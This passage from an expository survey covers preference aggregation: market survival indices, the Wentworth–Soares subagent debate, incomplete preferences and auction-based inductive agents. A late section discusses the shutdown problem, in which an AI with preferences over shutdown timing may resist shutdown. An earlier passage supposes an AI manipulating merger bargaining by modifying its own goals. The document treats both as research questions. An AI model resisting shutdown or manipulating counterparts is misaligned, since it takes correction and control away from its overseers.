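The cake example shows that a principal can still gain by lying about their beliefs. Suppose Alice believes the probability of red is 70 percent and Bob believes it is 45 percent. If both report honestly and start with equal weights, neither has more than twice the other's weight after either color, so the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20. If Alice instead reports 95 percent, the robot gives her the whole cake when it sees red and gives it to Bob when it sees green. Alice now expects 21 by her real beliefs,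 while Bob expects only 16.5 by his. Critch lists making honesty worthwhile among the problems that the theorem leaves open.

### Traders who also spend

Each of Critch's principals loses weight only by forecasting worse than the others. Traders in an economy also consume, and those who consume too quickly end up poor even if they forecast perfectly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the effects of forecasting and consumption in a single number.

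Their model has one consumption good and infinitely many periods. In each period one of several states occurs, with the same probabilities every time, and each trader has a fixed belief about those probabilities. A trader values consumption t periods from now at β^t times its value today, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient traders. Markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every state at every date. The total supply of the good stays between fixed bounds, and no trader rules out a state that can occur. Each extra unit of consumption is worth less to a trader than the last, but the first small amount is worth so much that no trader would choose to consume nothing.

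In complete markets like these, competition leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation. The allocation therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, as in Critch's theorem, and the weight on a trader's consumption at date t is its initial weight times β^t · P(h). Taking logarithms and averaging over many periods gives the rate at which this weight grows, apart from a term that is the same for everyone. Blume and Easley call this rate the survival index:

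survival index = ln(discount factor) − KL divergence.

If a trader's index is lower than someone else's, its consumption tends to zero.

A trader with logarithmic utility and discount factor β consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period and bets the rest by the Kelly rule. If outcome x occurs, its wealth is multiplied by β · p(x)/q(x), where p(x)/q(x) is the Kelly bettor's factor and β is the fraction of wealth left after consumption.

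Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. One trader believes the chance of heads is 55 percent and has a discount factor of 0.99, while the other believes it is 60 percent and has a discount factor of 0.98.

| Belief in heads | Discount factor | ln(discount factor) | KL divergence | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0.0051 | −0.0151 |
| 60% | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |

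The patient trader dominates despite its wrong belief. With logarithmic utility, it typically takes about 900 flips to build a lead of 100 to 1 from equal wealth. The price of heads then settles at 55 cents, even though the market included a trader who knew the true probability from the start. The patient trader would still have won if it had put the probability of heads as low as about 53 percent.

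If both traders assign heads a 60 percent probability, the more patient one still ends up with everything, and it reaches the same lead after about 450 flips. Shared beliefs therefore make a mixture permanent only if the parties are also equally patient. A subagent that badly wants a voyage this year will give up its claim on later years to get it, and this may be an excellent trade by its own standards. After many years, though, the agent will serve only the goals of its most patient subagents.

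The index does not include a trader's attitude to risk. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more generally that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in any Pareto-optimal allocation. The proof covers traders who learn. Among equally patient Bayesians whose hypotheses include the truth, those with fewer parameters to estimate have the advantage. Sandroni (2000) had shown, in a less general model, that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those traders and any whose forecasts converge to theirs survive.

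When supply is not bounded, survival can depend on more than beliefs. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) studies a growing economy in which traders judge their consumption against a habit. Its survival index includes risk aversion and the strength of the habit as well as beliefs, and when habits are strong enough, the most risk-averse trader can be the one who survives.

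Even a trader tied for the highest index can vanish if there are four or more possible states and its belief lies between those of other tied traders. With two or three states, every tied trader survives, in the sense that its consumption keeps recovering. A trader with an intermediate belief does best when the states have occurred in nearly the expected proportions, because any large deviation favors a rival with a more extreme belief. With four states, the counts can drift away from those proportions in three independent directions, and a random walk in three dimensions eventually stops returning to its starting point.

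### How less accurate traders survive

The survival index assumes that traders can bet on everything they disagree about. Suppose instead that two farmers can plant seed or eat it but cannot bet on the harvest. The optimist overestimates the harvest and plants 80 percent of the seed on hand, while the realist forecasts accurately and plants 70 percent. They get the same weather, so each harvest multiplies the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's by 8/7. If they start with equal wealth, the optimist is more than 100 times as rich as the realist after 35 harvests. The mistaken forecast makes the optimist save more, and without betting, the realist cannot profit from the mistake.

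An earlier version of *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2002) found that this kind of over-saving can drive out traders with more accurate beliefs even when all traders have the same discount factor. Pessimism can have the same effect if a trader who fears a bad harvest saves more as a precaution. Whether optimism or pessimism helps a trader depends on the trader's utility function, so incomplete markets do not consistently favor either. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) simulated limits on how much households could borrow against collateral and found that households with inaccurate beliefs survived.

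Even complete markets can preserve a mixture if traders have recursive preferences. These use separate numbers for how much a trader dislikes risk and how reluctant it is to postpone consumption, whereas the usual models use one number for both. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, analyzed two traders who have the same recursive preferences but permanently disagree about how fast the economy will grow. For a wide range of plausible preferences, either both traders survive or the less accurate one dominates.

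Borovička explains in a 2013 draft that both traders can survive because prices look most wrong to a trader who is nearly broke. The rich trader's beliefs then set the prices, so the poor one expects a very high return on its investments. If it readily postpones consumption when returns look high, it saves a larger fraction of its wealth than the rich trader does, and the extra saving can more than make up for poor investment results. When the traders' fortunes reverse, the other one saves more, so neither disappears.

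QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's model, shows that both traders can survive only if risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity measures how readily a trader shifts consumption over time in response to returns. If risk aversion is lower than the inverse, luck may determine which trader ends up with everything. In the usual models, risk aversion equals the inverse, and the more accurate trader wins.

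The conditions are especially simple if one trader is exactly right and the economy's total output is certain, so that the two are betting on an event that affects nothing else. The mistaken trader then survives, however large its mistake, if the elasticity is greater than 1 + 1/γ, where γ is risk aversion. The results for an elasticity of 1.5 are as follows.

| Risk aversion | Long-run outcome |
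|---|---|
| 10 | Both traders survive |
| 1 | The accurate trader dominates |
| 0.25 | One trader dominates, and luck decides which |

At low risk aversion, a trader that has lost money makes such volatile bets that it is likely to lose more, which can ruin even the accurate trader. If total output is risky, very high risk aversion also ends the mixture. Risky investments then pay a large premium, and the more optimistic trader earns more of that premium because it holds more of those investments.

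Borovička's mechanism would preserve goals inside an agent only if a subagent that was losing influence used less of its remaining influence because it thought the agent's current beliefs were badly mistaken. Nothing in Critch's theorem makes subagents do this, since his principals are ordinary expected utility maximizers.

A trader can lose her wealth and still influence prices. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) describes an investor who never revises her beliefs and whose share of consumption tends to zero. She can affect the prices of very long-term bonds because her optimistic and pessimistic errors may cancel out in those prices, even though both kinds cost her wealth.

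### Whether the parties would merge

Some theorists use Pareto optimality to predict what agents will become when they merge. If two AIs with the same beliefs combine, they should choose a merger on the Pareto frontier, where neither can do better without the other doing worse. Every point on the frontier maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, so the merged AI should be an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Bargaining determines only the weights. If the point they want lies on a straight stretch of the frontier, they may have to toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become.

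A critic of this view gives an example in which Alice's and Bob's utilities are each proportional to how much cake they have. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. With equal weights, every division of the cake scores the same, so the slightest extra incentive could send all of it to one of them. They could toss a coin for it, but whoever lost would want to back out.

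Defenders of the weighted sum reply that this underestimates how willing such agents are to gamble. If Alice's utility is proportional to cake, she will accept no cake in half of all possible worlds in exchange for slightly more than twice as much in the others. Suppose the merged agent can make 12 cakes a day for whichever of them is easier to supply that day, or 8 for the other, and each is easier to supply half the time. If it splits its resources evenly every day, each of them averages 5 cakes. If it weights them equally and always supplies the easier one, each averages 6. The problem also disappears when each values additional cake less the more they have. With logarithmic utility, each gets a share of the cake equal to their share of the weight.

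The critic accepts these calculations but thinks they depend on ideal bargaining. If Bob turns out to be cheaper to supply every day, Alice never gets any cake, and nothing in the merged agent separately protects her interests. To avoid this, they would have to anticipate every possible situation before fixing the weights, which real parties cannot do.

The critic's deeper objection is that the parties may not trust each other with full control. In a marriage, it could be efficient for one partner to make every decision while giving proper weight to the other's wishes. Few people would agree to this, because the partner with all the power would have little reason to keep giving that weight. Couples instead divide responsibilities and put up with some inconsistent decisions, just as democracies accept some inefficiency to avoid trusting anyone with total power. If the parties will only accept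 a merger that leaves each of them some control, the best one available may not maximize any weighted sum.

One answer is that AIs could build their successor together. Each would watch the construction to verify the new agent's program, then shut down and hand over its resources. The critic replies that this works only if the program contains an explicit utility function that the parties can read and combine. Two neural networks that nobody can interpret would have the same trust problem as before. Even a readable utility function can be manipulated. For example, an AI could modify itself so that it would be furious without cake, then truthfully demand a larger share.

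The parties might guard against this by basing the weights on each AI's original goals, which they could infer from its training records. The critic doubts that this would work between equally capable agents, since an AI's ability to detect deception grows along with its rival's ability to deceive. Another participant suggested that AIs would benefit from being able to reveal their inner workings when the other side does the same. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place, so that the spies could report that no attack was coming if a radar raised a false alarm.

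If simple, explicit goals make merging easier, agents without them may feel pressure to adopt them. One participant worried that people, or AIs that share human values, might simplify their goals to join a powerful coalition before they understood what they wanted. The critic answered that few existing agents want their goals simplified, so they have a common reason to resist this kind of competition.

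## A two-good market whose choices depend on who is rich

The AIs and couples in the debate about mergers are separate parties deciding whether to become a single utility maximizer. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses a market as its main example to argue that a group of utility maximizers can avoid exploitation without merging into a single maximizer. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, concluded that people and other complicated systems might be better described as groups of subagents than as single maximizers.

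A money pump works on cyclic preferences. Someone who will pay a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to swap C for A ends up with A again, three cents poorer. An agent whose preferences have no cycles can't be exploited this way. But having a utility function also requires being able to compare any two options, and some agents can't. Wentworth imagines one that prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. It isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent agent would swap if paid a penny.

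A committee of two will behave this way if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and each has a veto. Wentworth argues that when there are finitely many options, any preferences without cycles match the choices of some committee of utility maximizers who must all agree. A market resembles such a committee because no trader has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off.

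### Peppers and mushrooms

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) illustrates the claim with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. For p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log p + ½ log m and Bob's is ½ log p + log m. The price is an exchange rate between the two goods, not a probability.

A trader with logarithmic utility divides its wealth in proportion to the numbers in front of the logarithms, for the same reason that a Kelly bettor divides wealth in proportion to probabilities. Alice therefore keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers and Bob keeps one third of his. If Alice's wealth share is w, the fraction of all wealth that the market spends on peppers is

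w · 2/3 + (1 − w) · 1/3 = (1 + w)/3.

So the market's apparent taste is an average of its members' tastes, weighted by wealth, just as the price among Kelly bettors is a weighted average of their beliefs.

If a mushroom costs 3 peppers, Alice holds 6 peppers for every mushroom and Bob holds 1.5. (The dialogue has these holdings swapped by mistake, so its figures differ from those here.) In one market, Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. In another, Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. An outsider offers each market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, all or nothing.

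Alice would have half as many mushrooms and 1.5 times as many peppers. Her utility would change by ln 1.5 − ½ ln 2, or about +0.06, so her market accepts. Bob would have half as many mushrooms and three times as many peppers. His utility would change by ½ ln 3 − ln 2, or about −0.14, so his market refuses, even though the outsider is offering twice the going price. Bob would sell only about 3,300 mushrooms at that rate.

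This shows that the price does not determine what a market will accept. It doesn't yet rule out a utility function over total goods, because the two markets own different totals. Suppose instead that the market always owns 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and the outsider offers 30,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

| Alice's wealth share | Wealth spent on peppers | Price of a mushroom | Response to the offer |
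|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 6 peppers | Refuses |
| 50% | 50% | 3 peppers | Refuses |
| 100% | 67% | 1.5 peppers | Accepts |

A utility function over totals would give the same response in every row. The market accepts the trade only if Alice has more than about 91 percent of the wealth, because otherwise she doesn't gain enough to compensate Bob for his loss.

Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state, meaning an internal variable that affects the market's choices but doesn't appear in its total holdings. The market's history determines this state. If Alice and Bob start with equal wealth and bet nearly all of it on tomorrow's weather, the totals stay the same, but the market will accept the outsider's offer if Alice wins and refuse it if Bob wins.

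The market also has no preference about its own hidden state, since neither trader will agree to become poorer. Wentworth compares this to a traveler who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. The traveler's preferences are consistent if we count "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states, but no trip leads from one to the other.

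### The missing representative agent

Wentworth equates this with what economists call the non-existence of a representative agent, a single imaginary consumer whose choices match those of a whole economy. Economics has several such results, and they don't all mean the same thing.

The closest result to the pepper market is a theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1953. He showed that everyone, rich or poor, must spend an extra dollar in the same way for total demand to depend only on total income and not on how people divide it. Alice would spend 67 cents of an extra dollar on peppers and Bob would spend 33, so moving a dollar from one to the other changes total demand.

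Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, set a stricter test. They consider people whose utilities V(x; a) have the same general form but differ in a parameter a, such as patience or dislike of risk. A representative agent exists if, for some weights λ that add up to 1 and some parameter ā,

Σ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢ xᵢ; ā)

for every possible allocation of goods. Jackson and Yariv proved that this requires V(x; a) = c · x + h(a), where c is the same for everyone. In other words, each good must have a fixed value per unit, which is the same for all people and does not fall as they get more of it.

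To see why, suppose two people have equal weights and one gives the other a pepper. The average holding stays the same, so the representative agent's utility does too. The pepper must therefore be worth the same to both people, however many peppers each already had. Logarithmic utilities don't meet this condition, even if everyone has identical tastes, because a pepper is worth more to someone who has few.

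When people share the same goods, as a household does, the condition is weaker but still excludes most utility functions that economists use. Jackson and Yariv give the example of people with constant relative risk aversion, meaning that each person's caution about gambling a given fraction of a reward doesn't depend on the reward's size. If two such people, with risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, add their utilities with equal weights, their joint risk aversion is 0.5 when the shared reward is 1 but only about 0.24 when it is 100.

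This couple has no representative agent in Jackson and Yariv's sense, yet it maximizes a utility function, the sum of its members' utilities. So Jackson and Yariv's theorem that a group usually can't have the same kind of preferences as its members doesn't prove Wentworth's claim that a market may have no complete preferences at all. Two readers who searched the economics literature for a general proof of that claim found none. The pepper market is at least a counterexample to the idea that every market that resists exploitation has a utility function over its total goods.

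### Preferences over who gets what

In the dialogue, which is based on real conversations with Wentworth, Soares replies that the market should have preferences over who gets what, not over total goods, because Alice cares about her own peppers and Bob about his. A trade in which Alice gains 30,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms is a different outcome from one in which Bob does. The hidden state appears only when someone adds up the holdings without tracking who owns them.

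Economists have a similar idea. Cochrane (2023) explains that the usual representative agent depends on complete markets, where people can insure even against losing a job. Without such insurance, a generalized representative agent still exists, but its utility depends on how consumption is distributed across people as well as on the total.

In the dialogue, Wentworth answers that the market still passes up guaranteed gains. Suppose someone offers it two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, so the market gets nothing. Soares replies that competent traders would accept both and then settle up.

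| | Alice's peppers | Bob's peppers | Bob's mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Second trade | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Alice pays Bob | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Each of them ends up one pepper better off. Alice's transfer to Bob is her side of an agreement to stop vetoing. It is not a trade at the market price, since she gets nothing for it at the time.

The utilities alone don't determine how large this payment should be. Alice could keep both spare peppers or give both to Bob, and we can't choose between these outcomes by adding up the utilities, because their scales are arbitrary. Soares accepts that the parties need a shared idea of what is fair. He suggests a deal that gives each of them a utility halfway between those of their best and worst possible deals, because this midpoint rule doesn't depend on the scales.

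Side payments are not always necessary. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. Even if they can't pay each other, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, and each then expects to gain $499,999.50. This works only if whoever loses keeps the agreement.

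In a comment on the dialogue, Wentworth wrote that Soares's argument had changed his mind considerably and was correct at least for markets of fairly intelligent agents. He remained unsure about less intelligent ones. The dialogue mentions the pancreas and the thalamus, which compete for the body's energy but are unlikely ever to negotiate side payments. One reader thought payments would be difficult even within an intelligent mind, because parts with little in common would have to pay each other through a chain of intermediaries, and each intermediary would have to find its own exchange worthwhile. The reader compared this to a medieval French villager trying to send ten dollars to a villager in China.

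### A contract to give up vetoes

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) generalized Soares's reply. In their example, John and David share a pizza and occasionally get the chance to replace it with another. Either can veto a replacement. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the rest.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
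|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, so they can gain by giving up these two vetoes together. They then act as one agent that ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

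Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then receive one offer, which is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. Without a contract, they end up with mushroom 30 percent of the time and pepperoni 10 percent. With the contract, they end up with each 20 percent of the time. Anchovy stays at 40 percent and sausage at 20 percent. The contract therefore replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both of them wanted.

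The bargain needs adjusting if one veto matters more often than the other. If they start with anchovy three quarters of the time, David's concession takes effect three times as often as John's. David would lose on average by giving up his veto completely. But if he gives it up with probability one third, the overall chance of anchovy stays the same and both gain. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the parties decide which vetoes to give up by drawing random numbers when they sign the contract.

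The general argument applies whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. For John and David, the three options are pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. According to Wentworth and Lorell, any such group can gain from a randomized contract. If a group has no such trio, its options fall into ranked sets, with no preferences within a set, and numbering the sets in rank order gives a utility function. A group that keeps signing contracts until no gains remain therefore becomes a utility maximizer.

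A similar contract would give the pepper market a utility function even over its totals. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to maximize a sum of their utilities, with Alice's influence weight fixed at w, her wealth share on the day they sign. This is the kind of weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem describes. If they own P peppers and M mushrooms in total and always divide them in the best way, the market ranks totals by

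(1 + w)/3 · ln P + (2 − w)/3 · ln M.

The formula gives peppers the same importance as before, but w is now a constant. If Alice has 90 percent of the wealth, the market without a contract refuses the offer of 30,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, because no division of the goods would leave both traders at least as well off. With this contract, the market accepts and Bob loses, so he would sign only if he expected larger gains from other offers. History still matters, because the market would have a permanently different utility function if Alice had been poorer when they signed.

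### What the contract assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several gaps. They assume that John and David agree about which offers are likely. If John and David disagree, there may be no probabilities of giving up the vetoes that suit both of them. However, they could then bet with each other, which would bring back the shifts of influence in Critch's theorem.

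The example also makes the parties shortsighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign the contract. A farsighted pair might accept a mushroom pizza that neither of them likes much if they knew vegetarians nearby would trade sausage pizzas for it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing each pizza's utility with its value as a step toward later trades. These values change over time, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The odd mix of shortsighted trading and farsighted planning could be realistic, though, if a designer or evolution chose the agent's preferences in advance.

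The parties must also be able to reach a deal and enforce it. One reader gave the example of two castaways who are slowly dying when a boat arrives with room for one. A coin toss would give each an even chance of rescue, but the reader expected them to fight instead. The pizza contract works partly because John and David expect many small decisions, so neither loses much in any one of them. A subagent that could lose everything in one decision has more reason to keep its veto.

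### Avoiding losses without complete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any trade that some part of the agent dislikes. In his comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he proposes an alternative called the Caprice Rule. An agent following it looks ahead and avoids any plan that is worse than another available plan. If the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it will at least make the first trade. It may stop there, because it doesn't consider anchovy worse than pepperoni.

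Thornley concludes that missed gains can't push an agent to complete its preferences. An agent that sees the better sequence of trades can follow it without changing its preferences, and one that doesn't see it will never know that it missed anything. On this view, Wentworth and Lorell showed that a farsighted designer might complete a shortsighted agent's preferences, not that the agent would do so itself.

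Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. An agent might refuse anchovy because it can't be sure that anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley answered that the agent can treat this uncertainty as a lottery. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is 50 percent, an agent that accepts anchovy has some chance of ending up with pepperoni and otherwise keeps the anchovy. The agent may have no preference between this lottery and keeping its mushroom pizza, in which case neither choice is a mistake.

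Another commenter thought that keeping the mushroom pizza would still be a mistake, because an agent that accepted anchovy can get something better than mushroom if a pepperoni offer comes, and otherwise has something no worse. Thornley replied that comparing plans this way leads to cycles. The following three weather-dependent plans show what he means.

| | Sun | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
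| Plan 2 | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Plan 3 | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 in the sun, and the agent has no preference between them in other weather, so by the commenter's standard it should choose plan 1 over plan 2. Likewise, it should choose plan 2 over plan 3 because of the rain, and plan 3 over plan 1 because of the snow. But if sun, rain and snow are equally likely, all three plans give the same chance of each pizza, so it would be strange to prefer any of them. The commenter's standard is therefore too strong as a general rule, even if it seems reasonable for a single choice.

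*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) supports Thornley with formal proofs. Petersen's agent chooses among the plans it currently finds acceptable, excluding any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He also finds that its preferences don't gradually become complete as it makes more choices if it never encounters options it hadn't considered. If it does encounter such options, the number of options it can't compare limits how far the process can go.

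Petersen illustrates the remaining dispute with a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will choose the hay, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay to water. A critic of Petersen's argument replied that the agent has in effect completed its preferences at the start, by picking a plan and sticking to it. They agree on what the mule does, but disagree about whether a preference is what an agent does or what it would have been willing to do.

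These rules suit a single agent with incomplete preferences better than a market. For John and David to follow the Caprice Rule, John has to accept anchovy and trust David not to veto pepperoni afterwards. If David can change his mind, John needs a promise, which serves the same purpose as the contract. Thornley's objection is therefore weaker when the agent's parts are separate subagents with real vetoes.

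### What each side concludes about AI

Soares expects any AI powerful enough to matter for human survival to take whatever free resources are available. If the AI consists of subagents, he expects them to find a way to act as one. He doubts that studying markets or bacteria will reveal much about such an AI, because both pass up gains that a smarter system would take.

Wentworth is still unsure how an AI would get to that point. An intelligence that begins as a market of weak subagents may become more capable without its subagents getting smarter, so they may never learn to negotiate. Similarly, if human values come from a market of weak subagents, he isn't sure he would want to improve himself by making each subagent a better negotiator.

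The dispute matters for a proposal about shutting down AI systems. An AI that cares when it is shut down may have a reason to resist shutdown or to bring it about. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) proposes training AIs to have incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference between early and late shutdown, even if one becomes slightly more attractive. Such an AI would not give up anything to change when it is shut down. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument defeats this proposal unless someone finds a way around it.

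Thornley believes that designers can choose to leave an AI's preferences incomplete, but he acknowledges a serious weakness. An agent usually protects its preferences because changing them would lead it to choose things it now considers worse. Filling a gap would not have this effect, so the agent has no obvious reason to keep the gap. He suggests that training might make an AI value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, though he wouldn't want to rely on this.

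A reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested giving one subagent a veto over any plan that would stop people from switching the AI off. Wentworth answered that someone would still have to write a utility function for that subagent, which is the original problem. The subagent might also trade its veto away if subagents can make contracts with each other.

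## Auctions for control of action

The traders in the pepper market could veto each other's choices, so some decisions ended in deadlock. An auction avoids this by giving control of the next decision to the highest bidder. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use such auctions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* to build what they call a bounded rational inductive agent. Like a logical inductor, this agent has limited computing time, but its traders compete to choose actions rather than to set the prices of sentences.

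### Promises, bids and allowances

The agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite list of options, and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each choice. Its traders are programs called hypotheses. For every decision, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. It bids the promised amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

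Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 1 always promises 0.7, but its recommendations always earn 0.5.

| Win | Wealth before | Bid | Reward | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis still promises 0.7, but after three wins it can bid only what its advice is worth, so a rival that promises and delivers 0.55 will outbid it. Uncertain rewards can bankrupt it. If its recommendations paid 1 or 0 with equal probability, two zeros at the start would reduce its wealth to 0.3 and then to nothing.

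A hypothesis without money can return to the auction because every hypothesis receives an allowance, whether or not it wins. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the hypothesis in place i on the list receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. The allowances for all hypotheses total about 1.64/n in round n, and less than 24 over a million rounds. Other schedules work too, as long as each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time and the average amount paid out per round tends to zero.

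Hypotheses start with no money, so those late on the list may wait a very long time before they can cover a promise of 1. The first hypothesis can do so after one round's allowance. If the others never win an auction, the second needs 31 rounds, the third 4,550 and the fourth about 5 million.

### The two criteria

The auction is one way to build a bounded rational inductive agent, but any agent that meets two criteria qualifies. One is that it does not overestimate, meaning that in the long run its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.

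The other criterion, coverage, concerns hypotheses that infinitely often promise more reward than the agent's own estimate. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if it has tested the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends, and the hypothesis's record in these tests falls toward minus infinity. The record is the total reward in the tests minus the total the hypothesis promised.

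Bookkeeping shows that the auction meets both criteria. The hypotheses' total wealth equals their allowances plus the rewards they have received, minus the bids they have paid. Wealth is never negative, so total bids can exceed total rewards by at most the total allowance. After 1,000 rounds, this limits the average overestimate to about 0.012.

As for coverage, a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have less than 1 unit of wealth, because otherwise it would have bid its full promise and won. But its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost nearly all of that allowance in tests.

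Judging hypotheses against their promises also protects them from unfair tests. Suppose the agent is offered several numbers and receives the one it picks. One hypothesis always picks the largest. Another picks the smallest number above one half, or the largest if none is above one half. The first hypothesis is better, but it will have the lower average reward if the agent happens to test it only when all the numbers are small. Its record will still never fall below zero, because it can promise exactly the largest number each time.

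### A digit of pi or a sure payment

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a very distant binary digit of π. If it can't predict the digit, it should value the second option at 0.5, like a coin toss, and take the certain 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how their agent learns this when it repeatedly chooses between a new digit and a new sure payment. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises its exact value. Its record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis earn about 0.5 on average, so its record keeps rising. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

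In the long run, the agent's estimate must be at least the larger of the payment and 0.5, and its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate. If the payments alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, always taking the payment yields an average of 0.5, and so does always taking the digit. The bounded rational inductive agent has to average 0.55, so in nearly every round it must take the digit when the payment is 0.4 and the payment when it is 0.6.

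In an auction, hypotheses that recommend the digit and hypotheses that recommend the payment would share control indefinitely. Their shares of wealth can be a misleading measure of that control. If the only hypotheses were one that promises the exact payment and one that promises 0.49 for the digit, the second would gain about 0.01 per win and its share of wealth would tend to 1, but the first would still make half the decisions. No promise can exceed 1, so a hypothesis with 1,000 units of wealth can't bid more than a hypothesis with one unit.

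The coverage criterion also solves the five-and-ten problem, in which a pessimistic trader can keep a logical inductor from ever trying the better option. A hypothesis that recommends taking ten and promises a reward of 1 outpromises an agent that expects 0.5. The agent then has to test the hypothesis, and it receives the promised reward. A pessimistic hypothesis cannot prevent this test, because its pessimism only lowers its own bid in the auction.

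### What converges

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a reward that a fast program can calculate, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the average of those guarantees. The same holds for options whose rewards are random, or that an agent with limited computing power can't predict. These results concern averages, so the agent may keep making bad choices as long as they become rare. The results also don't limit how long the agent takes to learn.

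The agent also needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent wasn't going to take, and promise a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test that promise.

The theory does not use regret to evaluate an agent. Regret here means how much smaller the agent's reward was than the reward from the best available option. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why with a case in which rewards depend on the agent's own tendencies. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and option 2 gives p/4 more than option 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but gets only 1/4. If it always chose option 1, it would get 3/4, but with a regret of 1/4 because option 2 would have given 1.

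When two of these agents play a game against each other, the criteria allow many outcomes. Suppose each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 1/3 by defecting. A correlated strategy profile is a joint pattern of play, such as always cooperating or taking turns to defect. It is individually rational if each player gets more than it could guarantee alone. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any such pattern, some pair of bounded rational inductive agents ends up playing arbitrarily close to it. In this game, the possible outcomes include permanent cooperation, which averages 2/3 each, and taking turns to defect, which averages 1/2 each.

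To see how cooperation can last, suppose both agents estimate a reward of 0.6 and cooperate in almost every round. Each occasionally tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1. The other agent also defects in those rounds, so the hypothesis earns only 1/3 and its record falls. Defecting while the other agent cooperates would have earned 1, but neither agent ever tries it.

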